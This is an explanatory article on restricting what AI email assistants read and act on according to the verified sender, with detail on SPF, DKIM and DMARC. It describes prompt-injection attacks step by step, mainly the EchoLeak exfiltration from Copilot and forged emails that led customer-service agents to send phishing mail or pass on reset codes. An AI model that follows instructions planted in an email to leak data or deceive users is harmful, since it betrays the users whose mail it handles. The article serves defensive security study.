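# Restricting what AI email assistants read and act on by who sent the message

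## Why the sender of a message might decide what an assistant may read

An inbox assistant is an AI system that reads a person's or an organisation's email and summarises it, answers it or acts on it. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works across Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Unlike a company's own files, a mailbox accepts text from anyone who knows its address. Some strangers now write for the assistant as well as its user, in an attack called prompt injection. The attacker places text in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows it as an instruction.

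One proposed defence is to let the assistant use only mail from the user's contacts, from the organisation's own domains (the part of an address after the @ sign), or from addresses that the receiving mail server has authenticated. A sender gate is any rule that decides what an inbox assistant may do with a message based on who sent it. Whether such a gate protects anyone depends on facts about email, people and software, starting with what happens to a message between the mailbox and the model.

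### From the mailbox to the model

An inbox assistant is a language model surrounded by ordinary software that does most of the mail handling. In Microsoft's description of Copilot, the user types a request, and the software searches the emails, chats and documents that the user can open. The software adds what it finds to the request and sends the combined text to the model, whose response then appears on the user's screen. Microsoft calls tying a response to such material "grounding", and its help page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources. Researchers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation.

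To search, many systems of this type turn each passage of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. Other assistants simply fetch the newest messages, or process each message as it arrives.

Some assistants can also act. To do so, the model writes a structured request to use a tool, such as "send" with an address and a message body, and the surrounding software carries it out.

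Copilot fetches only items that the user has permission to open, which include any email in the user's mailbox, even one from a stranger. None of the steps Microsoft lists depends on who wrote the email.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved emails as one sequence of text, and produces its answer from the whole. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes prompt injection to this joining of texts, arguing that a model cannot take account of where each piece came from while processing its input.

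Willison compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection because database commands have a strict grammar and software can pass the visitor's text along separately, as data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that free-form language has no such grammar to check against. In the kind of prompt injection that arrives by email, which they call indirect prompt injection, the attacker types nothing into the assistant and only supplies text that its search will later pick up.

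Willison makes a strong claim. Developers can put labels around outside text and tell the model to ignore commands within it, which may well help. But the label is more text in the same input, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

Attackers can hide such instructions from the recipient. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four common methods found by Barracuda, a security company: comments in the message's HTML code, text styled to be invisible, data in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits) and zero-width characters. In one of Barracuda's examples, a hidden block in an invoice email directed the AI to add a fake priority task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker, so the attack can work even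 if the assistant has no tools.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft an attack it named EchoLeak, which could steal data from Copilot with a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and it was publicly disclosed on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

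The attacker in this scenario could only send email and could not query Copilot, which was open only to the target organisation's employees. Ravia (2025), the report by the people who found the attack, describes how it worked. Willison was discussing this report under the same title.

The email first had to get past a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, which Microsoft used to keep them from reaching the model. Aim Labs worded the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

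Then the email had to turn up in a search. Aim Labs made it long, with headings such as guides to employee onboarding, common HR questions and leaves of absence, and repeated the same attack instructions under each. If the search software indexed long emails in pieces, a question on any of these topics could bring up a piece containing the instructions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in its demonstration this was enough to get the email retrieved for questions on various topics.

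After the email arrived, the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and the software put part of the attacker's email into the model's input alongside internal material. The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that input and write it into a web address on the attacker's server.

Getting the data out took more work. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation that puts the address on its own line. The user would still have had to click such a link, so Aim Labs had the model write an image instead, which a browser requests automatically. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address passed to it, so it relayed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker. Aim Labs also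 wrote in the email that, for compliance reasons, the "recipient" should never refer to the message, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

Ravia reports that the attack worked from any sender's address, and that Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting or user action that would have prevented it. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

Willison says EchoLeak fits a pattern he calls the "lethal trifecta", also found in a dozen earlier cases, in which an assistant has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and some way of sending data out. Microsoft's fix blocked this particular attack, but the assistant was still exposed to malicious text. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported in March 2026 that researchers at the security company Permiso had tested Copilot by adding text to an email,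 and got it to show a believable security alert inside its own summary. Real phishing emails now also contain text aimed at assistants. *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Defender filter caught almost 10,000 email prompt injection attempts in four weeks.

### Reading gates and action gates

Microsoft's classifier had to judge the EchoLeak email by its wording, which could pass for a message from one person to another. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not hopeless, and says good examples for training a classifier are scarce. With a sender gate, ordinary software checks the sender against a rule before the assistant does anything with the message, so the wording does not affect the result.

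Ravia's diagnosis of the flaw suggests that the sender matters. The report describes EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation" (LLM is short for large language model). An email from outside the organisation, which ought to carry few privileges, steered the model towards data from inside it. The underlying idea is least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own name. On either view, the model should not have received the outsider's email and the company's secrets in one input with nothing to separate them.

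One kind of sender gate, a reading gate, keeps a message out of the model's input. The user can still open the message in the mailbox, but the assistant cannot find or use it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested a preview rule that does this for external mail. Reddy and Gujral expect this kind of gate to stop the EchoLeak attack, which they write "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown external senders to answer questions about internal projects.

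They based this conclusion on public accounts and did not rerun the attack. In their own table of defences, which they call theoretical, they rate defaulting to internal sources less favourably, saying that it prevents only the scope violation and fails against the final, automatic leak. The two verdicts are compatible if the default keeps out the attacker's email but does nothing about hostile text that has got in some other way.

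An action gate lets the model read the message but restricts what the assistant may do next. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant might summarise it but could not send mail or open other files until the user approved. Reddy and Gujral recommend asking for consent before an assistant fetches anything from an outside site. That becomes an action gate if the software asks only when the assistant has read mail from an untrusted sender.

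In Willison's terms, a reading gate removes the exposure to malicious text, at least from senders the rule blocks. An action gate leaves the exposure but removes either the assistant's access to private data or its means of sending that data out. It is easy to define "action" too narrowly. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email by itself. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer, so a gate on the "send" tool would not have stopped it. In Permiso's tests, the harmful output was only text on the user's screen.

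Designs can limit both what the assistant reads and what it does with that material. Reddy and Gujral would have the assistant answer from internal sources by default and bring in outside mail only when the user explicitly asks for it. Even then, it would not mix outside and inside material without authorisation.

### The argument for gating

Anyone with an email account could have carried out the EchoLeak attack. If an assistant reads, or acts freely on, only mail from trusted senders, an attacker must first become a trusted sender or find a way to write under a trusted sender's name. The argument for this restriction is that few attackers will manage either, and that keeping out the rest is worth the drawbacks. It depends on six premises.

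1. The receiving system can verify the sender's address. The "From" line that mail programs display is text, and the sending software can set it to anything. A gate therefore needs better evidence than the line itself, and the usual candidates are SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three checks that receiving mail servers run.

2. The rule for calling a sender trusted picks out people who will not attack. A verified address shows at most where a message came from. The gate also needs some test of whom to trust, such as membership of the organisation or a history of correspondence, and the people who pass it must be people without hostile intentions.

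3. The trusted account is in its owner's hands. An attacker who has stolen a colleague's password can send from the colleague's real account. The address is then genuine and the colleague is still on the list.

4. The sender wrote all the text in the message. Trust in a person extends to what that person writes, while an email may also contain forwarded messages, quoted replies and attachments by other people. A gate that looks only at the sender lets all of it in on the sender's credit.

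5. The software actually enforces the restriction. With a reading gate, this means that an excluded message does not reach the model by another path, for instance as a copy in a shared folder. With an action gate, it means that the restriction covers every route by which the assistant can affect anything, image requests included.

6. The excluded mail is worth less than the harm the gate prevents. New customers, job applicants and prospective suppliers all begin as strangers, and an assistant that cannot see their messages does less for its user. An action gate excludes no mail, so the matching cost is the work that the assistant may no longer do without asking.

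An attacker can succeed if only one of the first five premises has an exception. A forged address, a hijacked account or a single forwarded paragraph is enough to bring in hostile text under a trusted name. The argument can still hold despite some exceptions, because a gate that stopped most attacks might be well worth having. The sixth premise would then be a comparison between the attacks the gate stopped and the useful mail or work the user gave up for it.

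## What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove about a message

SPF, DKIM and DMARC results are better evidence for a sender gate than the "From" line, but a "pass" on any of them proves less than the word suggests.

### One message, two sender addresses

Suppose Dana works for Millbrook, a paper supplier, and emails an invoice to a customer. Millbrook owns the domain millbrook.example, and the customer owns buyer.example. Dana's mail program sends the message to Millbrook's mail server. That server uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory of internet domains, to find the customer's mail server, then connects to it.

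Millbrook's server first gives a return address and the recipient's address. The return address is called the envelope sender, and other servers use it to report a failed delivery. Millbrook's server then sends the message itself, which starts with header lines such as the date and subject. The "From" line contains the header From address, which the customer sees. Most mail programs don't show the envelope sender.

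The two addresses can differ for good reasons. If Millbrook sends invoices through a billing company, that company may put Millbrook's address in the header and its own on the envelope, so that it can deal with failed deliveries. The basic delivery protocol verifies neither address, so a stranger with a mail server can write dana@millbrook.example in the header and send the message to anyone.

### SPF checks the sending server

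SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a server is allowed to send mail for the domain in the envelope sender. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers in DNS. When a server connects to deliver a message, the receiving server fetches the list for that domain and looks for the connecting server's IP address. If the address is on the list, the result is "pass". If not, it is "fail" or a weaker verdict such as "softfail", depending on how the owner wrote the list.

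*Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019), the standard for recording the results of such checks, describes SPF as a form of authorisation. A pass shows that the domain's owner approved the server to send mail on the domain's behalf. It does not validate anything else about the message, including the text and the header From address.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current DMARC standard, notes that anyone, including an attacker, can publish an SPF list for a domain they own. An attacker who owns bulkpost.example can therefore send a message with that domain on the envelope and Dana's address in the header, and SPF will pass. The pass is valid only for bulkpost.example, a name the customer probably never sees.

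### DKIM checks a signature on parts of the message

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature carried in the message itself, so it does not depend on the route the message took. Before sending Dana's email, Millbrook's server computes hashes of the body and of selected header lines. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The server signs the hashes with Millbrook's private key and adds the signature in a new header line, which also names the signing domain and lists the header lines the signature covers. The customer's server fetches the matching public key from Millbrook's DNS records, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

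A DKIM pass shows that someone with access to Millbrook's key signed the message, and that the signed parts have not changed since. The signature must cover the From header but need not cover the subject. Kucherawy notes that somebody could rewrite an unsigned subject without invalidating the signature. This matters for an inbox assistant because it reads subject lines as well as bodies. An organisation can refuse signatures that leave out the subject and record the result as "policy" instead of "pass".

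A DKIM signature covers the From line but doesn't verify that the address there belongs to the sender. The owner of bulkpost.example can put Dana's address in the From line and sign the message with the key for bulkpost.example, and the signature will be valid. Mailing lists and other services that handle a message in transit may also add signatures, so one email can carry several from different domains.

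### DMARC ties the checks to the visible address

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects the other two checks to the address the customer sees. The receiving server takes the domain from the header From address and looks in DNS for a DMARC record that applies to it. It then takes the envelope domain, if SPF passed, and the signing domain of every valid DKIM signature, and compares each with the header From domain. In short:

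A message passes DMARC if a DMARC record exists and at least one of SPF and DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the From address. For SPF, that is the envelope domain, and for DKIM, it is the signing domain.

The attacker's message from bulkpost.example now fails, even with an SPF pass and a valid signature, because both belong to the wrong domain.

The owner of the header From domain chooses how close the match must be. Strict matching requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed matching, the default, requires only that they belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail.millbrook.example matches millbrook.example. Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed matching sufficient. However, relaxed matching also lets anyone who controls a subdomain produce a pass for the main domain. This is one of several gaps between the checks that forgers can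 exploit.

To apply relaxed matching, a server has to know where an organisation's domain begins. For example, two companies whose domains end in .co.uk are not part of the same organisation just because they share that ending. The previous version of DMARC suggested using a public list of such endings, but different servers could use different lists. In the revised version, the server looks for DMARC records at the domain itself and then at its parent domains, making at most eight queries.

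A DMARC record also states what the owner would like to happen to mail that fails:

- **none**: the owner expresses no preference.
- **quarantine**: the owner considers the mail suspicious, although it may be valid.
- **reject**: the owner considers the failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid.

These are requests, and the receiving server decides what to do. The revised standard forbids servers to reject a message solely because the policy is "reject". A server with no other evidence must treat the message as though the policy were "quarantine". Herr and Levine doubt that this will change much, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and many still reject it.

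A quarantined message often ends up in the junk folder, which is still part of the mailbox, so an assistant that searches that folder could read a forged message. A sender gate therefore needs to check the DMARC result and cannot assume that every message in the mailbox passed.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical standards for email, issued the revised DMARC specification on 19 May 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. The previous version, from 2015, was only an informational document.

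### Four messages and their results

The table below shows four emails that Dana's customer receives. Millbrook publishes a DMARC record with the policy "quarantine". The third email comes from an attacker who registered mil1brook.example, with the digit 1 in place of the second "l", and correctly set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. Dana sent the fourth email to a trade mailing list, which added a footer and passed it on to subscribers. The names are invented, but the result lines use the standard format.

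| Message | Result line from the customer's server | What an assistant can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice from Millbrook | `mx.buyer.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=millbrook.example; dkim=pass header.d=millbrook.example; dmarc=pass header.from=millbrook.example` | Millbrook's domain authorised the message | That Dana wrote it, or that the bank details are right |
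| Forgery using Millbrook's exact domain | `mx.buyer.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bulkpost.example; dkim=none; dmarc=fail header.from=millbrook.example` | No valid check connects the message to Millbrook | Who wrote it, or that it is certainly a forgery |
| Lookalike domain | `mx.buyer.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=mil1brook.example; dkim=pass header.d=mil1brook.example; dmarc=pass header.from=mil1brook.example` | The owner of mil1brook.example authorised the message | That this owner has anything to do with Millbrook |
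| Genuine message altered by a mailing list | `mx.buyer.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=papertrade.example; dkim=fail header.d=millbrook.example; dmarc=fail header.from=millbrook.example` | No valid check connects the message to Millbrook | That somebody forged it |

The lookalike passes the same three checks as the genuine invoice. DMARC is working correctly here, because it tests whether the domain in the From line authorised the message, and the lookalike domain did. Kucherawy describes the same trick with examp1e.com. Herr and Levine place lookalike domains outside DMARC's scope, along with false display names, where the sender puts a familiar name such as "Millbrook Accounts" beside an unrelated address.

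Even on the genuine invoice, the DMARC pass validates only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, so the customer's server cannot confirm that the message came from Dana rather than a colleague or someone who had taken over a Millbrook account. At a public email provider, millions of unrelated people share one domain, so a gate that trusted the domain because one friend had an address there would trust all of them.

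A pass also doesn't show what the sender intends or whether the text is true. Herr and Levine write that a pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message, and that receivers may still reject mail that passes. The result line would be the same if Dana's invoice contained a prompt injection.

The forgery and the mailing-list message both fail. Their DKIM results differ, "none" for the forgery and "fail" for the mailing-list message, but the forger can change "none" to "fail" by attaching a made-up signature that names Millbrook. An assistant that has only the result lines therefore cannot safely accept the genuine message.

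### Why genuine mail fails

Simple forwarding can break SPF. In Herr and Levine's example, a bank customer gives the bank a university alumni address, which relays everything to the customer's real mailbox. The relayed message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's SPF list. If the university puts its own domain on the envelope, SPF passes for the university, but that domain does not match the bank's. DKIM usually survives because the relay has not changed the message. The standard therefore requires domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail and not rely on SPF alone.

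Mailing lists cause more trouble because many edit the messages they pass on. Adding a footer or a subject tag can invalidate the original DKIM signature, and SPF can't verify the author's domain because the mail now comes from the list's server. To get their messages delivered, some lists replace the header From address with their own. Others rewrite the author's address, so that bob@example.com might become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example.

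These rewritten messages can pass DMARC, but for the list's domain. A sender gate that trusts Millbrook but not the list will treat Dana's message as a stranger's. If the gate trusts the list, every subscriber who can post there can reach the assistant, and the gate can't use the DMARC pass to tell them apart.

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes the IETF's experimental attempt to fix this. Each participating server records the authentication results it saw when the message arrived and signs that record. In the fourth email, the list's server could have recorded that Dana's message passed DMARC before it added the footer. The customer's server could then have checked the chain of signatures and accepted the message despite the later DMARC failure.

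The customer's server has to trust the list, because a dishonest server can put a valid signature on a false record. An ARC signature also does not show what a server changed, so a message with a valid chain may contain text that the original author never wrote.

In their April 2026 draft, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, Adams and Levine conclude that ARC could not work across the internet unless receivers knew the signing servers' reputations. Nobody managed to build a reputation system on that scale. Even early adopters fell back on lists of servers whose records they would accept, which helped between organisations that already knew each other but did not scale. Adams and Levine recommend that operators stop relying on ARC between organisations, and they ask the IETF to reclassify it as historic.

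The proposed successor is DKIM2, a new version of DKIM. In the draft of 1 November 2026 (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*), every server that forwards a message adds a signature, and a server that alters the message also records how to reverse the change. The recipient's server could remove the footer from Dana's email and check Millbrook's signature against the original text. The signatures also record the envelope sender and recipient at each step, so receivers can detect when someone resends a signed message to people it wasn't meant for.

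DKIM2 could be useful to an inbox assistant, because software might treat the words Millbrook signed differently from those the list added. But DKIM2 is still a working-group draft, not a standard. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), a companion on how to use it, is also a draft, so neither can help with the message in the table today.

### Reading the result safely

An assistant usually opens the mailbox after delivery, too late to repeat every check. SPF, for example, depends on the IP address of the connecting server. The customer's server gets that address from the connection itself, but the assistant's software has to rely on what the customer's server recorded.

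Kucherawy defines the Authentication-Results header line for this purpose. It starts with an identifier for the organisation or server that ran the checks, here mx.buyer.example, then lists each method, its result and usually the domain or other detail that the method examined.

But a header line is just text, so the forger could include one that names mx.buyer.example and reports a DMARC pass for Millbrook. To prevent this, before the customer's server adds its own line, the standard requires it to delete any incoming line that carries its identifier, unless the line came directly from another server it trusts.

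An assistant that only searched the headers for "dmarc=pass" would be easy to fool, so the software that reads the results should use only lines with an identifier that the user or administrator has configured. It should ignore even genuine results from another organisation's server unless the administrator has chosen to trust that server. Kucherawy recommends leaving the feature off until someone has confirmed that the receiving server deletes forged lines.

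An email can also contain a complete earlier email as an attachment, with its own Authentication-Results line. That line may be old, or the attacker may have invented it, and receiving servers generally do not remove it. Mail programs should ignore such lines, and so should an assistant that unpacks attachments.

Ordinary code should read the authentication results before the model sees the message, because a model may treat a forged header line as real.

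The code should accept only "pass". DMARC can also return "temperror" or "permerror", when the check could not finish, and "none", when no DMARC record applies to the header From domain. The result "none" is different from the policy "none", which is set in a DMARC record. Code that blocked only "fail" would let through messages that forge any domain without a record.

An email assistant also needs a rule for messages with no SPF, DKIM or DMARC result. Mail between two colleagues may never pass through the server that runs the checks, so a missing result does not show that a message is internal or that it is forged.

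### How many domains publish DMARC

If Millbrook had no DMARC record, both its genuine mail and a forgery of its domain would get the result "none". A gate that relies on DMARC is therefore useful only for senders that publish a record.

Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar (2026), in *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise*, write that most large organisations now use DMARC. Many start with a policy of "none", and a smaller group has reached "reject". They give no percentages, so this is an informed impression, and Garcia-Tobar, who founded a company that sells DMARC services, has a commercial interest in the subject.

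They attribute the gap between publishing a DMARC record and enforcing it to fear of blocking genuine mail. A large company may have dozens or hundreds of systems that send email in its name, including outside marketing and software services, and its IT department often has no complete list of them. Herr and Levine advise that if people at a domain might post to mailing lists, its owner should spend at least a month at "none" and at least another month at "quarantine" before considering "reject".

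Archebelle-Smith, in *Email authentication*, an article from the email provider Fastmail, reports that in early 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to set up DMARC if they wanted reliable delivery. This requirement affects senders of newsletters and automated notices more than a small supplier whose staff send a few emails a day.

The DMARC policy matters less to a sender gate than to a spam filter. The receiving server determines "pass" or "fail" the same way under all three policies, so a forgery of a domain at "none" can still get "dmarc=fail", and the gate can act on that result. However, the owners of domains at "none" may not yet have found all their own systems that fail the checks, so a strict gate may block more of their genuine mail.

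The amount of malicious mail that passes is harder to measure. Under DMARC, receivers send domain owners regular summaries of the mail that used their domains, so Millbrook can see how often somebody else sends mail under its name. But the attacker owns mil1brook.example and chooses where the reports on it go. To calculate the share of malicious mail that passes, a receiver must first identify the malicious messages by some other means, and any figure depends on how well it does so. Kucherawy offers no estimate, but warns that spam can pass several of these checks, for instance because the spammer signed it.

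### Do assistants make authentication more important?

Archebelle-Smith argues that authentication should stop a convincing forgery before it arrives, because an AI assistant may not check it as a person would. A person may notice an extra character in the sender's domain or feel that something about the request is wrong, but an assistant scanning the inbox for tasks may miss these signs and act on the message's urgency.

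This argument holds when someone forges Millbrook's exact domain. The displayed address is correct to the letter, so even a careful reader cannot tell from it that the message is forged, but DMARC detects that Millbrook did not authorise the message.

Authentication works much less well against lookalike domains. Archebelle-Smith expects a person to notice the odd character in the domain and an assistant to miss it, and authentication does not catch it either. The article concedes that a scammer with a convincing lookalike domain and a proper DMARC record will pass, but still claims that authentication makes impersonation more costly and complicated. That is fair, but registering a domain and publishing a few DNS records is a small expense for someone hoping to redirect a company's payments.

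These checks are even less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker may not need to impersonate anyone. An attacker could have sent the EchoLeak email from a domain registered that morning and passed all three checks. If an assistant reads mail from every authenticated domain, authentication does little to stop such an attack.

Authentication becomes valuable when the software also has a list of trusted domains. A program that compares mil1brook.example with a stored entry for millbrook.example, character by character, will always detect the difference, which a tired reader might miss. Without authentication, the attacker could get past the list by typing Millbrook's real domain into the From line.

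## Forged senders that pass or escape the checks

A false address in the From line can still fool some AI agents. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes attacks that De Ceukelaire presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. In a few weekends, the research earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws.

A forged sender can get past a gate in four ways. The software may run no check, or it may run one and ignore the failure. It may check one address and act on another. Or the check may pass because a genuine server relayed the forgery or the attacker resent a message with a genuine signature. Developers can fix the first three in the assistant's own code, though mismatched addresses take more care. They can do much less about a false pass.

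### Agents that never check

One chatbot in De Ceukelaire's research emailed customers a transcript of their chat and let them continue the conversation by email. It identified customers by the header From address. When De Ceukelaire put a victim's address there, the chatbot treated the message as the victim's, and a simple prompt injection got it to send the victim a phishing email from the company's support address. Because that email came from the company, the victim's mail server would have been unlikely to flag it.

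The damage depends on what the agent can do, such as editing a profile, disclosing billing statements or transferring money. An attacker who forges an address does not normally see the agent's reply, because it goes to the victim. However, some agents also sent a copy to other addresses listed on the incoming message, so an attacker could get the reply by listing their own.

A forged message can also take effect later. In another attack in the article, an email forged in the name of an outside service tells a support agent what to do with the next message from that sender. The attacker then requests a password reset from the real service, and the agent passes on the code when it arrives. The second email is genuine and would pass any check. The software therefore has to check the sender before the agent remembers anything from a message, not only before the agent acts on it.

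Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or say how many agents resisted, so their work shows that the fault exists in live products but not how common it is. In an earlier case, Vissers and Van Hamme (2025) demonstrated a prompt injection against a working email assistant, using a forged email to take funds. They presented it in *How to Tame Your Dragon*, a talk at the BSidesSF security conference in April 2025. Both are researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and founders of Blue41, a company whose notice of the talk advertises advice on deploying agents securely. The published summary of the talk names neither the assistant nor the checks it ran, so it is unclear whether the forged email got past a check or the assistant had none.

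The fix is for the agent to check the receiving server's authentication result before using the sender's address for anything. If a company's mail system does not give the agent that result, the agent cannot reliably identify a customer by email and should ask the customer to sign in.

### Failures that nobody acts on

A mail server can run every check, record a failure and still deliver the message. Often the domain's owner has asked for nothing stricter. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which about two-thirds of the million most popular domains had the DMARC policy "none" in May 2020. Today's share may be lower, since Google and Yahoo placed new demands on bulk senders in 2024.

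Liu and colleagues opened accounts at 16 email providers and sent them genuine and forged messages through various forwarding services. Outlook usually put mail that failed DMARC in the junk folder, even if the domain's policy was "none". Gmail, Onet and Zoho delivered such mail to the inbox with a warning. Five providers, including Outlook and Fastmail, put failing mail in the spam folder even when the policy was "reject".

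A warning in the mail program may help a person, but an assistant that fetches message text through an API doesn't receive that warning unless its developer passes along the result of the sender check.

Users can also override the checks. All 16 providers allowed this in some form, although several did not allow it for domains with the strictest policy. Overrides help when a supplier's mail keeps failing the checks. If Dana's customer tells the mail program always to deliver mail from millbrook.example, Millbrook's invoices reach the inbox, but so do messages that forge its domain. An assistant that assumes every message in the inbox has passed the checks will trust those forgeries, even though the customer only chose to have the mail delivered.

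Some providers made exceptions for forwarded mail because forwarding often causes legitimate messages to fail the checks. Gmail accepted mail that failed the checks if it was forwarded through Gmail or Outlook and the claimed sender's domain had a policy of "none" or "quarantine". Liu and colleagues used this exception to send a Gmail inbox a forged message that appeared to come from alipay.com, a payment company's domain. A separate bug in Gmail suppressed the warning that should have accompanied the message.

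They recommend that providers enforce "reject" policies. The revised DMARC standard forbids rejecting a message solely because of such a policy. An inbox assistant can avoid this disagreement by not reading messages that fail DMARC and leaving them in the mailbox for the user.

### One address checked, another used

Suppose Millbrook has an AI agent that answers customers' emails. An attacker sends it a message with two author addresses, one at the attacker's domain and one belonging to a customer. De Ceukelaire found a design that failed on a message like this. The authentication layer checked the attacker's domain, which passed. The agent then looked up the account for the victim's address and sent its data to the address in a third field, which the attacker had also filled in.

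SPF validates the envelope sender, but DKIM validates the domain named in the signature, as *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) explains. The article's account of this attack wrongly says that both validate the envelope sender. Millbrook's billing company, for example, might send invoices with its own domain on the envelope and a signature from Millbrook. A gate that attributed the DKIM pass to the envelope sender would then credit the billing company instead of Millbrook.

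The article also cites RFC 822, an old email standard, as allowing several From lines. The newer RFC 5322 requires exactly one, although that line may list several addresses.

Many programs accept malformed messages anyway. Chen and colleagues tested 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, including web interfaces. They found 18 types of attack, even though they assumed that the impersonated domain had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and that the provider rejected mail that failed DMARC. Every provider was vulnerable to some attack in which its server verified one address and a mail program displayed another.

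Of the 29 servers and programs, 19 accepted a message with more than one From line. All five providers in that group used the first line for DMARC, but iCloud's web interface and the Windows Mail program displayed the last one. When the From line was missing, 7 of the 19 mail programs tested displayed an address from another field, which DMARC does not check.

Invisible characters caused a similar problem in Outlook. When a sender added one to the end of a domain, the server looked for a DMARC policy under the altered name, which nobody had registered, and found none. The web page still showed the familiar domain. An inbox assistant could recreate this flaw if its software strips the invisible character after the server's check. The cleaned address would then match Millbrook's entry on the approved-sender list, even though the server had checked a different name.

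At six of the ten providers, components within a single mail server also interpreted the same message differently. Gmail's server, for instance, could fetch the key from the attacker's domain and then report a valid signature from facebook.com, because two of its components used different rules for where a domain name ended. At other providers, the attacker used a domain name containing punctuation that has a special meaning in email headers. One component wrote the whole name into the Authentication-Results line, but the DMARC component read only the first part, which was the name of the impersonated company.

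An assistant's software often reads that same line, so it can make the same error even when the right server wrote it. Domain registrars accept only letters, digits and hyphens, with dots between the parts, so a program can, as a precaution, reject any result whose domain contains other characters.

De Ceukelaire also found an attack that required no forgery. The attacker wrote from their own address and put the victim's address in a comment, which email addresses may contain and mail servers ignore. The mail system authenticated the attacker correctly, but the agent passed the full text of the address to the company's account system, which treated the comment as part of the request and returned the victim's profile. In another test, adding a comment to an address gave the attacker three more guesses at a login code, because the software limiting attempts counted the altered address as a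 new one.

DMARC cannot prevent this, since its result was right. The software has to extract the address once and use only that address afterward. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for ordinary mail programs, in which the server passes on the address it verified along with the result, so that no later program needs to interpret the headers again. They warn that extra software for cleaning up headers can introduce new differences in how programs read them. Fastmail's server did this when it removed a stray space, which caused its web interface to display a line that its own check had ignored. An approved-sender list that matches on display names has a cruder version of the same weakness, because none of the checks covers those names.

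### Forgeries that earn a genuine pass

Careful code can catch all the attacks described so far that rely on mismatched addresses in the message, but not a forged message that the receiving server reports as passing DMARC for the right domain.

One cause is that many companies share the same mail servers. If Millbrook rents its email service from Microsoft, its SPF record lists Microsoft's servers, which also send mail for many other customers. SPF can't tell which customer sent a message. The provider has to stop one customer from sending mail in another's name, normally by restricting the From addresses each customer can use.

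Liu and colleagues found that automatic forwarding got around this restriction at six providers, including Outlook and iCloud. The attacker forged a message on an outside server and had an account at the provider forward it to the victim. The message then came from a server on the impersonated domain's SPF list, with a matching envelope address, so it passed DMARC. In a test, they delivered a message from an invented address at state.gov, the US State Department's domain, to a Gmail inbox without any warning, although the domain's DMARC policy was "reject". More than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains were open to this kind of forgery, as were 32% of US .gov domains.

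Mailing lists can also make forged mail pass. Suppose a university has a DMARC policy of "none" and runs a list on its own domain. An attacker sends the list a message in the name of a professor who is allowed to post there. The message fails DMARC, but the list accepts it and sends it on from the university's servers, so it now passes and looks like internal mail. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains were potentially vulnerable.

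They also exploited a flaw in how Zoho handled ARC, the system for passing authentication results along a chain of servers. Shen (2020) had documented the flaw in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*. Zoho misread the records that certain other providers added, so it treated mail forged to appear from any domain as having passed DMARC.

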